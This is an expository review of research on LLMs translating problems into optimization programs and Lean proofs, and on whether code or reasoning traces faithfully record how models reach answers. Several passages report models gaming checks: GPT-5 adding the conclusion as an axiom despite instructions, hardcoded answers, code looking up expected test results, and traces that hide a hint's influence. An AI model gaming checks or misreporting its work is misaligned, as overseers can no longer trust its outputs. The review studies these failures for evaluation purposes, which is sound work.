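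SAC-Opt's corrections depend on how well it compares the two sentences. A version that needs less computation replaced the model's judgement with a numerical measure of their similarity. It made more corrections on every benchmark, often three or four times as many, yet accuracy was 6.9 points lower on average. On the NLP4LP benchmark, it scored slightly below the version with no correction. Many of the extra corrections must have been unnecessary, though the paper doesn't report how many correct pieces of code either version broke.

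The model that describes the code also receives the original problem, along with the original sentence as a guide to length and style. The prompt forbids copying, but a model given the intended meaning of a line may overlook what the line actually means. The round-trip check on Texas laws avoided this by hiding the original rule from the model that translated the logic back into words.

The comparison cannot check a constraint that is missing from the initial list, but such omissions seem to be uncommon. A manual review of three harder benchmarks found extraction errors in 8 of 171 problems, and few of them involved constraints or objectives. On IndustryOR, the reviewers found 4 extraction errors in 42 problems, but the finished programs were wrong on about 15. For most of the wrong programs, the comparison must have passed faulty code or the rewriting must have failed to fix it.

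### A model trained to recognise wrong translations

SAC-Opt relies on a general-purpose model to judge meaning, whereas in SemOPT, Zhou and colleagues train a small model only for this task. The small model takes a problem and a program and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well they match.

The training data consist of pairs of programs for the same problem, both of which run. One gives the right answer and the other doesn't. Some of the wrong programs are natural mistakes, and the researchers made others by altering correct programs, for example by reversing an inequality, deleting a constraint or allowing fractions of a whole item. If *R* is the score before conversion to the 0–1 scale, *P* the problem, *C*₊ the correct program and *C*₋ the wrong one, training minimises

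−log σ(*R*(*P*, *C*₊) − *R*(*P*, *C*₋)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

This quantity shrinks as the correct program's score rises further above the wrong one's. The deleted constraints matter most because they train the scoring model to detect the kind of omission that DRAGO misses.

For each new problem, SemOPT has a language model write a program. If the program crashes, the model revises it using the error messages, for up to three rounds. SemOPT accepts the program if it scores above 0.6. Otherwise it searches for a better one at three levels: the general strategy, the mathematical model and the code. At each level the language model proposes four options. SemOPT follows a promising option down to a finished program, scores that program, and uses the score to decide which branch to explore next. If the mistake was to treat vans as divisible, the search can return to that decision instead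 of adjusting the equations that follow from it.

With GPT-4.1 Nano writing the programs, SemOPT raised accuracy from 41.4% to 82.9% on ComplexLP, from 47.6% to 64.3% on IndustryOR and from 44.4% to 66.7% on ComplexOR. SAC-Opt, tested with the same model, scored 74.8%, 57.1% and 55.6%. SemOPT used 10 to 16 model calls per problem on the three benchmarks for which its paper reports the number of calls.

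The paper's headline claim is smaller, an average gain of 7.6 points over the strongest rival on these three benchmarks, but it still overstates the gain a user would see. It counts a problem as solved if any of SemOPT's candidate programs is right, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which one that is. When the scoring model selects one program, the average gain is 3.7 points. That is about three problems on ComplexLP, two on IndustryOR and less than one on ComplexOR, which has only 18 problems.

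The scoring model is useful but far from reliable. Given a random pair of programs, one correct and one wrong, it scores the correct one higher 74% to 83% of the time, depending on the benchmark. In one example, a problem implied that a firm could meet unfilled orders in a later period. The program that allowed for this scored 0.56 and the one that didn't scored 0.44, so SemOPT chose the correct program. In another test, Zhou and colleagues left a program unchanged but edited the problem so that quantities of food no longer had to be whole numbers. The score fell from 0.72 to 0.41. Although it is a single case, this is good evidence that the score depends on whether the program fits the problem, and not just on how tidy the code is.

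SemOPT can also replace a correct program with a wrong one if it gives the correct program a low score. The paper doesn't report how often this happens. On ComplexLP, accuracy was slightly lower when SemOPT searched on every problem (81.1%) than when it accepted programs that scored above 0.6 (82.9%), which may be partly because it replaced correct programs. Of the 40 problems that SemOPT still got wrong on the three benchmarks, 28 had a faulty mathematical model, 9 a faulty strategy and 3 faulty code. The faults in the mathematical models were most often in the constraints.

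### Choosing the language of the program

Preventing wrong translations starts with choosing the program's language. Wang and colleagues' comparison, described earlier for GPT-5.3-Codex, also covered two other models. Each table cell gives overall accuracy, then the share of returned answers that were correct.

| Form of program | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
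| Python | 63.4% / 81.2% | 60.6% / 85.6% | 29.1% / 60.9% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 70.2% / 89.3% | 71.6% / 87.8% | 43.9% / 83.9% |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 52.2% / 92.4% | 54.4% / 92.5% | 30.0% / 88.8% |

All three models got the most correct answers with Python and OR-Tools together, and the smallest share of wrong answers with MiniZinc. Adding OR-Tools to Python gave every model more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so plain Python is hard to justify for problems like these.

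The choice between the library and MiniZinc depends on how harmful wrong answers are and how useful correct ones are. For every 100 instances, GPT-5.3-Codex returned 8.4 wrong answers with the library and 4.3 with MiniZinc. Switching to MiniZinc avoids about 4 wrong answers but loses 18 correct ones. The switch is worthwhile only if, compared with having no answer, a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For the other two models, the threshold is about three times. A firm that checks every plan by hand would probably prefer the library, while one that acts on plans automatically might prefer MiniZinc.

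Both forms use the same solver, so a weaker solver doesn't explain the difference in overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are more fluent in Python. If so, the gap could close as models are trained on more MiniZinc. Their results cover only this solver, and another pair of languages might compare differently.

The prompts for this experiment also had to forbid two kinds of added code. Models often set their own time limits, which would have cut searches short. When told to use the solver library, they also tended to add a hand-written Python search that took over from the solver on hard instances. Other prompts for solver programs would benefit from the same prohibitions, since either addition can lead to a poor answer without an error message.

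### Asking for speed

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked for both correctness and efficiency. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither measure of accuracy changed by more than 3.6 points in any form, and the changes went in both directions. But when DeepSeek-V3.2 used the solver library, its overall accuracy fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, and the share of its returned answers that were correct fell from 83.9% to 67.8%.

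The programs hardly got faster in return, with median speed-ups between 3% and 12%. In the two Python forms, 40% to 63% of the instances that a model solved under both prompts took longer under the new one. The solver already does much of what the models' additions were meant to do, and those additions sometimes changed the problem. For example, the bus-timetable program fixed the number of shifts at an unproven minimum.

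The effect depends on how often a model's shortcuts are correct. On problems where GPT-5.3-Codex added tight bounds of this sort, its accuracy rose by 2.8 points on average, because most of the bounds were true. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell by 6.7 points on such problems. Bad shortcuts tended to survive further rounds of revision, which may be why revision helped least with programs written for speed.

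It is therefore safer to ask only for a correct program first. If it is too slow, the user can ask for a faster version and run both on instances that the slow one can finish. If their best values differ, at least one of the programs is wrong.

### Variable names and training

Meaningful names such as `free_miles_per_day` may help the model that writes the program. When Chen and colleagues removed meaningful names from their programs in 2022, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. A model uses the earlier lines of a program when it writes later ones, so a name can help it track what a number stands for. For example, `free_miles_per_day = 100` can make the model more likely to multiply by the number of days than `c = 100` would.

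The size of the effect is mainly of historical interest because it comes from a model that is long out of date. A current model may keep track of `c` well. Meaningful names are still worth requesting because they take no extra effort and a person checking the program needs them.

Training can also improve translation. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) trained models to translate mathematical statements into Lean, on the view that they need both knowledge of the formal language and the ability to work out what the original statement means. It used one set of training examples rich in formal knowledge and another that showed the reasoning leading from a statement to its translation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded translations that passed an automatic check.

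The larger model's first attempt was provably equivalent to a reference translation for 40.5% of the statements in the FormalMATH-Lite benchmark and 26.7% of those in ProverBench. These were the best results at the time, but most statements still had no translation known to be correct. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because an automatic prover can fail to prove that two statements are equivalent when they are.

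In optimization, specialised training seems to help most on problems that resemble the training examples. Zhou and colleagues tested SIRL, a model trained with feedback from solvers. It scored 98.1% on EasyLP's simple problems but only 45.2% on IndustryOR, slightly less than GPT-4.1 Nano, which had no specialised training. When SIRL wrote the programs for SemOPT, the score on IndustryOR rose to 66.7%, so a trained model can still benefit from repair.

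### Problems with two fair readings

Neither repair nor training can settle what a problem means if its wording allows two readings. Suppose the van problem said "from Monday to Thursday" without "inclusive". A firm that charges by calendar day would count four days, and one that charges by 24-hour period might count three. The bill would be £204 for four days or £179 for three, and a program that computes either amount would be faithful to a reasonable reading of the problem.

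One response to ambiguous wording is to set a convention for reading it. DRAGO takes "either … or" to mean exactly one of the two unless the text adds "or both". This makes its translations consistent, but the convention is sometimes wrong. For example, a rule that applicants need either a passport or a driving licence is almost certainly not meant to exclude people who have both.

It is better to ask the person who set the problem whether a plain statement is true, such as "A customer who collects the van on Monday and returns it on Tuesday pays for two days." Their answer shows which reading is correct, and they don't have to read any code. If they agree, the statement becomes a test. With no extra mileage, the program must give £90 for that hire, and a version that gives £45 has the wrong reading.

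A specific case like this is probably safer than a general rule because it already gives people an example to work through. In the experiments described earlier, programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw, and those who rejected an assertion had usually worked through an example.

Someone still has to notice when to ask the user a question. Xiao and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem, because models don't reliably recognise when they need help from a person. Comparing separate translations of the same problem can reveal some ambiguities. If one program counts three days for a hire and another counts four, and their bills differ, the user can be asked which bill is right. But if every translation adopts the same reading, the programs will agree and the user won't be asked. It therefore also helps to have the model list its assumptions about dates, units,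 limits and output format before it writes code, so that the user can correct them.

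## Whether the program shows how the model reached its answer

Suppose a customer disputes the £204 van bill, and the firm wants to show them the program as the source of that figure. It can do so only if the program faithfully records how the model produced its answer, which is a separate question from whether the program represents the right problem.

Reasoning that a model writes in prose may not show how it reached its answer. Lyu and colleagues reprint an example for a grade-school maths problem in which the final answer is 0, although 0 appears nowhere in the reasoning. The model wrote the reasoning before the answer, but nothing forced the answer to follow from it. In their method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, the model writes a program and a machine computes the answer from it. They say this guarantees that the program explains the answer.

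### What running the program guarantees

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a way to make this guarantee precise. They call the prompt *P*, the reasoning *C* and the answer *A*, and set three conditions for *C* to be faithful:

- Sufficiency: *C* settles the answer. Formally, the entropy *H*(*A* | *C*), which measures how uncertain *A* remains for someone who knows *C*, is low.
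- Completeness: for someone who knows *C*, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on *C*, so changing *C* can change the answer.

Jia and colleagues devised these conditions for prose chains, which can fail any of them. A program that a machine runs meets all three if it doesn't use random numbers or outside data. The program determines the output, the machine never receives the problem, and editing a line that matters changes the result.

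However, the program `print(204)` also meets all three conditions. The guarantee establishes that the answer came from the program, but the model may have worked out the answer before writing the program.

Lyu and colleagues concede that the translation step is "still opaque". The bakery program, for example, doesn't show why the model chose a minus sign. The guarantee also doesn't cover comments, because they don't have to match the code. When a question needs general knowledge, the program leaves out even more of how the model reached its answer. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model first states the densities of pears and water in prose, then writes a program that compares them. The program shows that the answer depends on those densities, but not where the model got them.

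The guarantee also no longer holds if the model works out the result itself. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve open models write an intermediate structure, such as a completed marking rubric, and then a decision that follows from it by a fixed rule. The researchers then edited the structure and asked for the decision again. In one task, the model tracked the variables in a short Python function line by line and then gave the function's output. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output consistent with its own tracking in 74% of cases. It was consistent with both its own tracking and, when asked again, the edited version in only 16% of cases.

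The model may sometimes have had good reason to ignore an edit, since it could still see the function and may have noticed that the edited value was wrong. But on three of the four sets of tasks, the average drop was about 18 to 23 points, so people can't rely on a model to follow their corrections. The problem largely disappeared when an external tool computed the decision from the structure. The researchers had switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, and models that reason at length might behave differently.

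### How far prose chains can be trusted

The chain that ended in 0 came from an early model. Today's reasoning models are trained to write a long prose chain, called a reasoning trace, before they reply, and a fair comparison has to include them.

The usual tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which cut chains short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on easy science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

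Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict each final answer partway through the trace in three ways: training a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), interrupting the model to make it answer, and asking another language model to read the trace so far. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the first two methods could often predict the answer from the start, long before the third could. Much of the trace was therefore written as if the model were still deciding when it had already settled on an answer.

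The reasoning looked more genuine on graduate-level science questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate on these questions, with a difference of 0.012 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.417 on the recall questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with a difference of 0.227 on the science questions and 0.435 on the recall questions. Models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which truncates reasoning traces at successive points, likewise reports that the steps after a certain point have little effect on the answer.

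A model that settles on an answer early may still write a sound argument for it, but it is worse when the argument leads to a different answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a multiple-choice physics question. Throughout 15 steps, the probability of the correct option, 1.58 m/s, estimated from the model's internal state, was at least 0.89, while the written calculation gave 0.5 m/s. That estimate may partly reflect a preference for a particular answer letter rather than knowledge of the solution.

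Traces may also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence 39.7% to 89.9% of the time. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final replies, so someone who sees only the reply misses most of them.

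A model can write an invalid derivation and still give the correct answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this using generated word problems in which every quantity and its dependencies are known, so derivations could be checked by machine. The researchers trained very small models from scratch on valid derivations of up to 15 operations. On problems of that size, nearly every correct answer came with a valid derivation, but on the hardest problems, with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid one. More than half of the invalid derivations had the right format and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. A model trained on lightly scrambled derivations was about as accurate as one trained on valid derivations, although none of its derivations passed the check.

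Puduppully and colleagues say they tested whether the written steps were valid, not whether the text records the model's real computation. Their models are also far smaller than any in practical use. Still, the results show that a correct answer isn't good evidence that the steps above it are valid, especially on problems harder than those in training.

Execution would have prevented the mismatch in the physics example, because the answer would have been the result of the calculation. It would not reveal whether the model had relied on a hint. If a user adds "I make it three days" and the model writes `days = 3`, the code contains no trace of the remark, which the model might have mentioned if it had reasoned in prose.

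### Solving the problem before writing the program

A reasoning model writes a long trace before the program, so the choice is no longer between prose and a program. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined what models do in those traces on 100 problems from each of four datasets: scheduling a meeting, planning a day of meetings in different places, solving logic-grid puzzles, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

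GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B wrote two programs for each problem, one in plain Python and one in a language for a solver or planner. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote one program per problem, which makes 2,000 programs in all. The Python and solver prompts told the models to let the program solve the problem instead of solving it themselves in prose.

The researchers looked for solver-like behaviour, their term for passages in which the model assigned, tested or ruled out values for the unknowns. In the pallet problem, "one lorry leaves 5 pallets, so I need two vans" would count, but "the firm can use at most one lorry" would not, because it only restates a rule. Another language model, Gemma 4, labelled each paragraph of the traces and agreed with a human's blind labels on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

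Such passages appeared in 85% of the traces and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, they contained a complete answer, so the models usually solved the problem before giving it to the machine they had been asked to use.

Usually the program then solved it again. Amonkar and colleagues sorted the 1,791 programs that ran by how much they took from the trace.

| Kind of program | What it would do in the pallet problem | Programs | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
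|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Print "two vans, one lorry" without computing it | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Set `lorries = 1`, as decided in the trace, and search only for the number of vans | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Search in an order chosen to return the trace's plan | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Search under the problem's own constraints | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

Programs of the first three kinds take something from the trace, and together they make up 9% of the programs that ran. Hardcoding was rarer still and came mostly from GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote 40 of the 47 hardcoded programs for the day-planning problems in Python.

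The last column covers only cases where researchers could check the trace's answer and found it wrong. The 0 out of 19 is almost true by definition, because a program that prints a wrong answer is wrong. The 32% success rate of the independent programs is more interesting, because it shows that a real search can find the right answer even when the model's trace got it wrong.

But 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the trace. Amonkar and colleagues point out that a program can share an error without copying any value, though their judge may also have missed some subtler copying. A likely explanation is that the model misread the problem once, then used that reading both to solve it in prose and to write the program. If so, the program really did search for an answer, but to a mistranslated problem. A trace and its program can agree on a wrong answer, as two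 translations with shared errors can, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

When the trace's answer was right, every kind of program was correct at least 93% of the time. All 26 hardcoded programs in this group passed, so checking the output can't distinguish them from programs that search. Reading the code or running the changed-input tests described earlier will expose a plain `print`. If the firm hires a second licensed driver, the cheapest plan becomes two lorries, but a hardcoded program has no limit to change and still prints two vans and one lorry. A partly fixed program is harder to spot because the line `lorries = 1` looks much like the licence rule, and a reader has to notice that the problem says "at most".

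Solving the problem in the trace didn't seem to affect accuracy. Among programs for the same problem, 1,000 extra tokens of solving were associated with a change in accuracy of half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Programs whose traces contained no solving crashed more often (25% compared with 12%), so working through a problem may help a model write code that runs.

The choice of language made a clearer difference. Solving took up more of the trace with Python than with the solver languages on all four datasets, especially in day planning, where the difference was 20 percentage points. In Python, the model has to program a search over the order of the meetings, and working out the order directly often seems to have been easier for it.

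The study has several limitations. The most capable closed models return at most a summary of their traces, so nobody outside the companies can measure how often they do this. The wrong-answer groups are small. When extracting day-planning answers, the judge sometimes combined two tentative plans, which exaggerates how often the traces were wrong.

### Hiding the values until the program runs

Amonkar and colleagues tried three ways to stop the solving. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced it by only about a quarter, but cut GPT-OSS-120B's hardcoded day plans from 40 to 0 or 1, depending on the wording. Some of the new programs still fixed the order of the meetings in advance, so part of the model's answer was still hardcoded in a less obvious form.

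Giving the model five problems at once reduced how much solving it did per problem by 62%. But it also shortened the rest of the reasoning by almost as much, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points.

The third method worked much better. The researchers replaced every value in the problem with a placeholder, such as `Person1` for a name, `T1` for a time or `D1` for a duration. The model wrote its program in terms of these placeholders, and the program received the real values only when it ran. In the van problem, the model might learn only that a customer has the van for `N1` days and drives `N2` miles, with `N3` free miles a day. It would then write:

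```python
free_miles = VALUES["N3"] * VALUES["N1"]
extra_miles = max(0, VALUES["N2"] - free_miles)
```

The model is never given the 520 miles, so it can't work out the bill in its trace or hardcode it. It has to describe how the quantities are related, which is what the translation step is for.

The researchers tested placeholders with Qwen and GPT-OSS on the two scheduling datasets. The amount of solving in the traces fell by 97%, from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. The true reduction may be larger because the judge tended to overcount solving in these traces. Accuracy showed no sign of a loss, rising by 2.6 points with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +5.9. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on day planning in Python, from 66% to 82%. Placeholders fixed 28 problems there, and in 13 of them the earlier program had carried over something from the trace.

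Using placeholders made Qwen's reasoning 54% longer, apparently because it tried to account for values the placeholders hid, such as an appointment that ends at midnight. GPT-OSS's reasoning became 31% shorter. Placeholders work only when a problem's values can be separated cleanly from its structure, so the researchers didn't try them on the logic puzzles.

Hiding the values doesn't prevent misformalization. A model can leave out `* VALUES["N1"]` as easily as `* days`, and the program will then overcharge anyone who hires for more than one day and exceeds one day's allowance. But placeholders do make that mistake easier to find, since a tester can run the same program with one day and then with four.

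### Code output in place of an argument

In the cases so far, the program's output has been the answer. In many chat systems, the model instead runs code while it reasons, reads the output and then writes the solution itself, so the answer does not come directly from the program.

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) selected 1,679 competition maths problems where code helps but code alone can't solve them. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 1,000 of these problems, with and without a Python interpreter. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter, and o4-mini gained the most, at 19.3 points.

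However, the written solutions often used code output in place of an argument, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call "tool-induced myopia". In one example, the model without tools derived the minimum of an expression. With the interpreter, it tried many values, reported the smallest result and stopped. Both answers were correct.

A program that tests *n*² + *n* + 41 for every *n* from 0 to 39 finds a prime each time. At *n* = 40, however, the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The code accurately records what the machine checked, but concluding from those checks that the formula always gives a prime would be wrong.

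To compare the quality of the reasoning, the researchers looked only at correct answers. For all seven models, solutions written with the interpreter left out more of the reference solution's steps, on average 48.8% compared with 46.2% without it. This measure also penalises valid solutions that take a different route. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the solutions written without tools for five of the models. It slightly preferred the solutions written with tools for o4-mini, and preferred them 58.6% of the time for Claude Opus 4. The paper's claim that reasoning "consistently deteriorates" is therefore too strong, although unjustified steps and assumptions did become more common with the interpreter, while arithmetic mistakes became less common.

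The researchers also read 70 of the most suspicious solutions, which had correct answers but were marked as poor by their automatic measures. They found the problem in 54.3% of them, but because of how these solutions were chosen, that figure doesn't estimate how common the problem is overall.

Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints improved its reasoning, according to the judge, but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training it to prefer solutions with a proper derivation improved the reasoning more, and accuracy was 27.6%. A good search is enough for a user who needs only the number, but not for one who needs a proof. Because the code ran correctly, that user may be less likely to notice that the proof is missing.

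### Invented axioms and convenient translations

This problem can also arise in proof assistants such as Lean when the model writes the axioms as well as the proof. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, but the model can make a proof easy by choosing the wrong axioms. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models do this. They count a mistranslation as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed, regardless of intent.

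Researchers gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem had premises in English and a conclusion to prove, disprove or leave as uncertain. At first, the models wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. Between 87% and 99% of the results compiled, and the researchers found no systematic gaming. When the models couldn't prove something, they usually reported that. Even when told to prove a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong, they mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

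When the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, unfaithful translations accounted for 34.7% of the wrong answers the researchers examined, compared with 16.0% without the hint. These percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases, so they are a reason for caution with such prompts but not a firm estimate of the hint's effect.

The results were different when the researchers split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms during the second stage in 107 of 909 attempts. The researchers excluded two of these because the problems were faulty. In 59 of the remaining 105, GPT-5 had added the conclusion as an axiom, which makes the proof trivial. It tended to do this after earlier proofs had failed.

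DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage. Its mistakes came in the first. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and asks whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proper proof needs a rule connecting the place to the event. GPT-5 kept the two apart in its translation, couldn't complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then reported "uncertain", apparently recognising that this wasn't legitimate. DeepSeek-R1 wrote:

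```
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
```

The premise and the conclusion are now the same statement. Lean accepts the proof, and the answer, "true", is correct, but the proof no longer includes the step the problem was meant to test.

GPT-5's additions are easy to catch by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage. A system could prevent them by accepting only the proof from the model and attaching it to the original axioms. In the experiment, the model had to return the whole file, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to change the axioms.

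No such comparison can catch DeepSeek-R1's mistake, because the file stays the same. Claude Opus 4.5, which judged the translations, missed this mistake and another in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Both errors were visible in DeepSeek-R1's trace, which in these cases was a better record of the translation step than the formal text. For the medals, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that reading the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial", then used that reading. For the design, it wrote that it had interpreted the phrase as referring to designs adored by Max.

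### What a program can be trusted to record

Three links connect the problem to the answer the user sees: from problem to program, from program to output, and from output to answer. Lyu and colleagues' guarantee fully covers the link from program to output. It holds for every program that a machine actually runs, including hardcoded programs and mistranslations. This is useful to the van firm because, if the bill is wrong, the mistake is in the program or the data it used, and someone can find the line and change it.

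The link from output to answer is just as reliable if the system copies the output unchanged. If the model reads the output and writes its own conclusion, a person has to check that the output supports everything in that conclusion.

No such guarantee exists for the link from problem to program. A program can't show why the model chose a formula, whether a hint influenced it, or whether it had already solved the problem in its trace. Placeholders can rule out an answer copied from the trace, but not a misreading. The trace is the only direct account of this link, so it is worth keeping with the program even though it may be incomplete or misleading. Jia and colleagues describe a code repair failure in which the prose describes a careful search for a bug, but the code just looks up the expected test results in a table. The code in that case shows what will run and the prose misdescribes it,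 but in the medals problem only the prose revealed what had happened.

Users of closed models may get only a summary of the trace, or nothing. They can still explain exactly how the program produced the bill, but they have to compare the program with the hire terms to justify it.

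## Measuring how often the translation is wrong

Checking one van bill shows only whether that bill is right. A firm that wants a model to write a program for every hire also needs to know how often the translation will be wrong, which means testing the model on a set of problems:

1. Choose the problems. Fix the prompt, the time limit and the number of repairs before running anything.
2. Run one program per problem. Record whether it returns an answer in the required form and whether that answer is correct. These counts give the run rate and the accuracy among programs that run.
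3. Draw a random sample of the programs. Have someone who doesn't know the scores compare each one with its problem, label it faithful or mistranslated, and note the cause.
4. Use a separate label for programs that failed because the problem left something unstated.

The sample has to include programs that gave correct answers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 programs return an answer and 810 of those answers are correct, so both rates are 90%. A reader labels 50 programs with correct answers and finds 3 mistranslations (6%), then labels 50 with wrong answers and finds 40 (80%). The other 10 wrong answers were due to search bugs or faulty answer keys. At those rates, about 49 of the 810 programs with correct answers and 72 of the 90 with wrong answers are mistranslated, or 121 in all. That is about 13% of the programs that returned an answer, and two-fifths of the mistranslated programs gave the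 correct answer. An audit of wrong answers alone, such as the one by Wang, Song and colleagues described earlier, can't find mistranslations that gave correct answers. The 100 programs that returned nothing need their own sample, since a misreading can also leave a solver with contradictory constraints.

### Sampling error

Suppose a reader labels 100 randomly chosen programs and finds 20 mistranslations. The best estimate of the rate is 20%, but another 100 programs would probably give a different figure. If *p* is the share found and *n* the number of programs labelled, a standard 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

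(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If a reader labels 100 programs and finds 20 mistranslations, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 13% to 29%. Labelling 400 programs and finding 80 mistranslations would narrow the interval to between 16% and 24%. If the reader finds no mistranslations in 100 programs, the true rate could still be nearly 4%.

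The share of errors from each cause is harder to estimate precisely, because the sample includes only the faulty programs. If 8 of the 20 mistranslations omit a constraint, the estimated share is 40%, with an interval from 22% to 61%.

The formula is valid only if the problems are independent, and benchmark problems often aren't. The retail-planning benchmark by Lian and colleagues has 190 problems, made from 38 types with five sets of numbers each. A model that misreads one version will probably misread the other four. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 got 43 of the 190 right, or 22.6%. The interval is 17% to 29% if all 190 are independent, but 12% to 38% if the five versions always succeed or fail together. The right interval lies between these two. Running the same problem several times doesn't add independent problems either, because it only shows how consistent the model is on that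 problem.

### Right answers from wrong programs, and the reverse

Most benchmarks score a program by comparing its answer with a stored one, so some wrong programs pass. The van program without `max(0, ...)` would pass because it prints £204 for the customer in the question. Peran and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a model's answers could match the best possible value even though the model had captured only half of the constraints.

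Answer matching also marks some correct programs wrong, because the stored answer may be wrong. Peran and colleagues report that 15% to 54% of the entries in optimization benchmarks are faulty, with the highest share in IndustryOR. If 15% of stored answers are wrong and a model solves 90% of the problems, it will score about 77% (0.9 × 0.85).

The survey concludes that published scores are "optimistic upper bounds". For most problems the opposite seems true, since a faulty answer key usually marks a correct answer wrong. A faulty key raises a score only when the model makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, which may happen. The survey lists a best score of 57% on IndustryOR, although only about 46% of that benchmark's problems would have sound keys at the highest error rate. Either the system matched some faulty answers, or the test used a corrected version of the benchmark.

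A correct program can also fail because of a convention that the problem never stated, as probably happened with the kidney exchange.

### Four ways to score a program

| Method | What it needs | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | A trusted answer for each problem | Passes wrong programs that reach the right number; fails correct ones if the key is faulty |
| Reference verifier | A trusted program that checks solutions to each problem | Passes under-constrained programs that happen to return a valid solution; needs a known best value to catch over-constraint |
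| Comparison with a reference program | A correct program, and a way to match up the variables | Repeats any mistake in the reference; may reject a correct program built differently |
| Model judge | The problem, the program and a hand-labelled sample to test the judge | Misses any misreading that the judge shares |

**Answer matching** takes the least effort, but its results depend on the tolerance. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) accept a difference of one part in a million. Lian and colleagues report results at 0.01% and at 1%. A loose tolerance passes programs with small mistakes in the numbers, while a tight one can fail a program because of rounding.

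A reference verifier catches many mistakes that can't be seen from a plausible total. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 tasks taken from operations-research papers, has a verifier for each task and a reference program that uses the commercial solver Gurobi. One task is to schedule power generators that all start switched off. Qwen3.8-Max limited how quickly output could rise between periods but left out the limit for the first period. The verifier rejected its plan because it produced 166.88 units where the start-up limit was 140.

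Over-constraint needs a different check. In a delivery task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two inequalities that together prevented any route from going directly from one customer to another. The fault was visible in the cost of its plan, which was 2,481 compared with 1,396 for the reference program.

Verifiers can be wrong too, so FrontierOR ran each one on the reference program's solutions. Any disagreement meant that at least one of the two was faulty. This test found verifiers with missing or badly written checks, and reference programs with missing constraints. But a language model had generated both from the same extracted formulation, so they could share a mistake that the test would miss. Fifteen specialists therefore also compared them with the original papers, and a typical task needed two or three rounds of repair.

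**Comparison with a reference program** can find faults that leave the answer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use a solver to look for a plan that only one of the two programs allows, and then for a pair of plans that the two objectives rank differently. If the solver proves that neither exists, the programs represent the same problem for those data. With 11 pallets to move, the programs with and without the licence rule both return £160, but the solver would still find a plan that only the faulty program allows, such as two lorries and one van.

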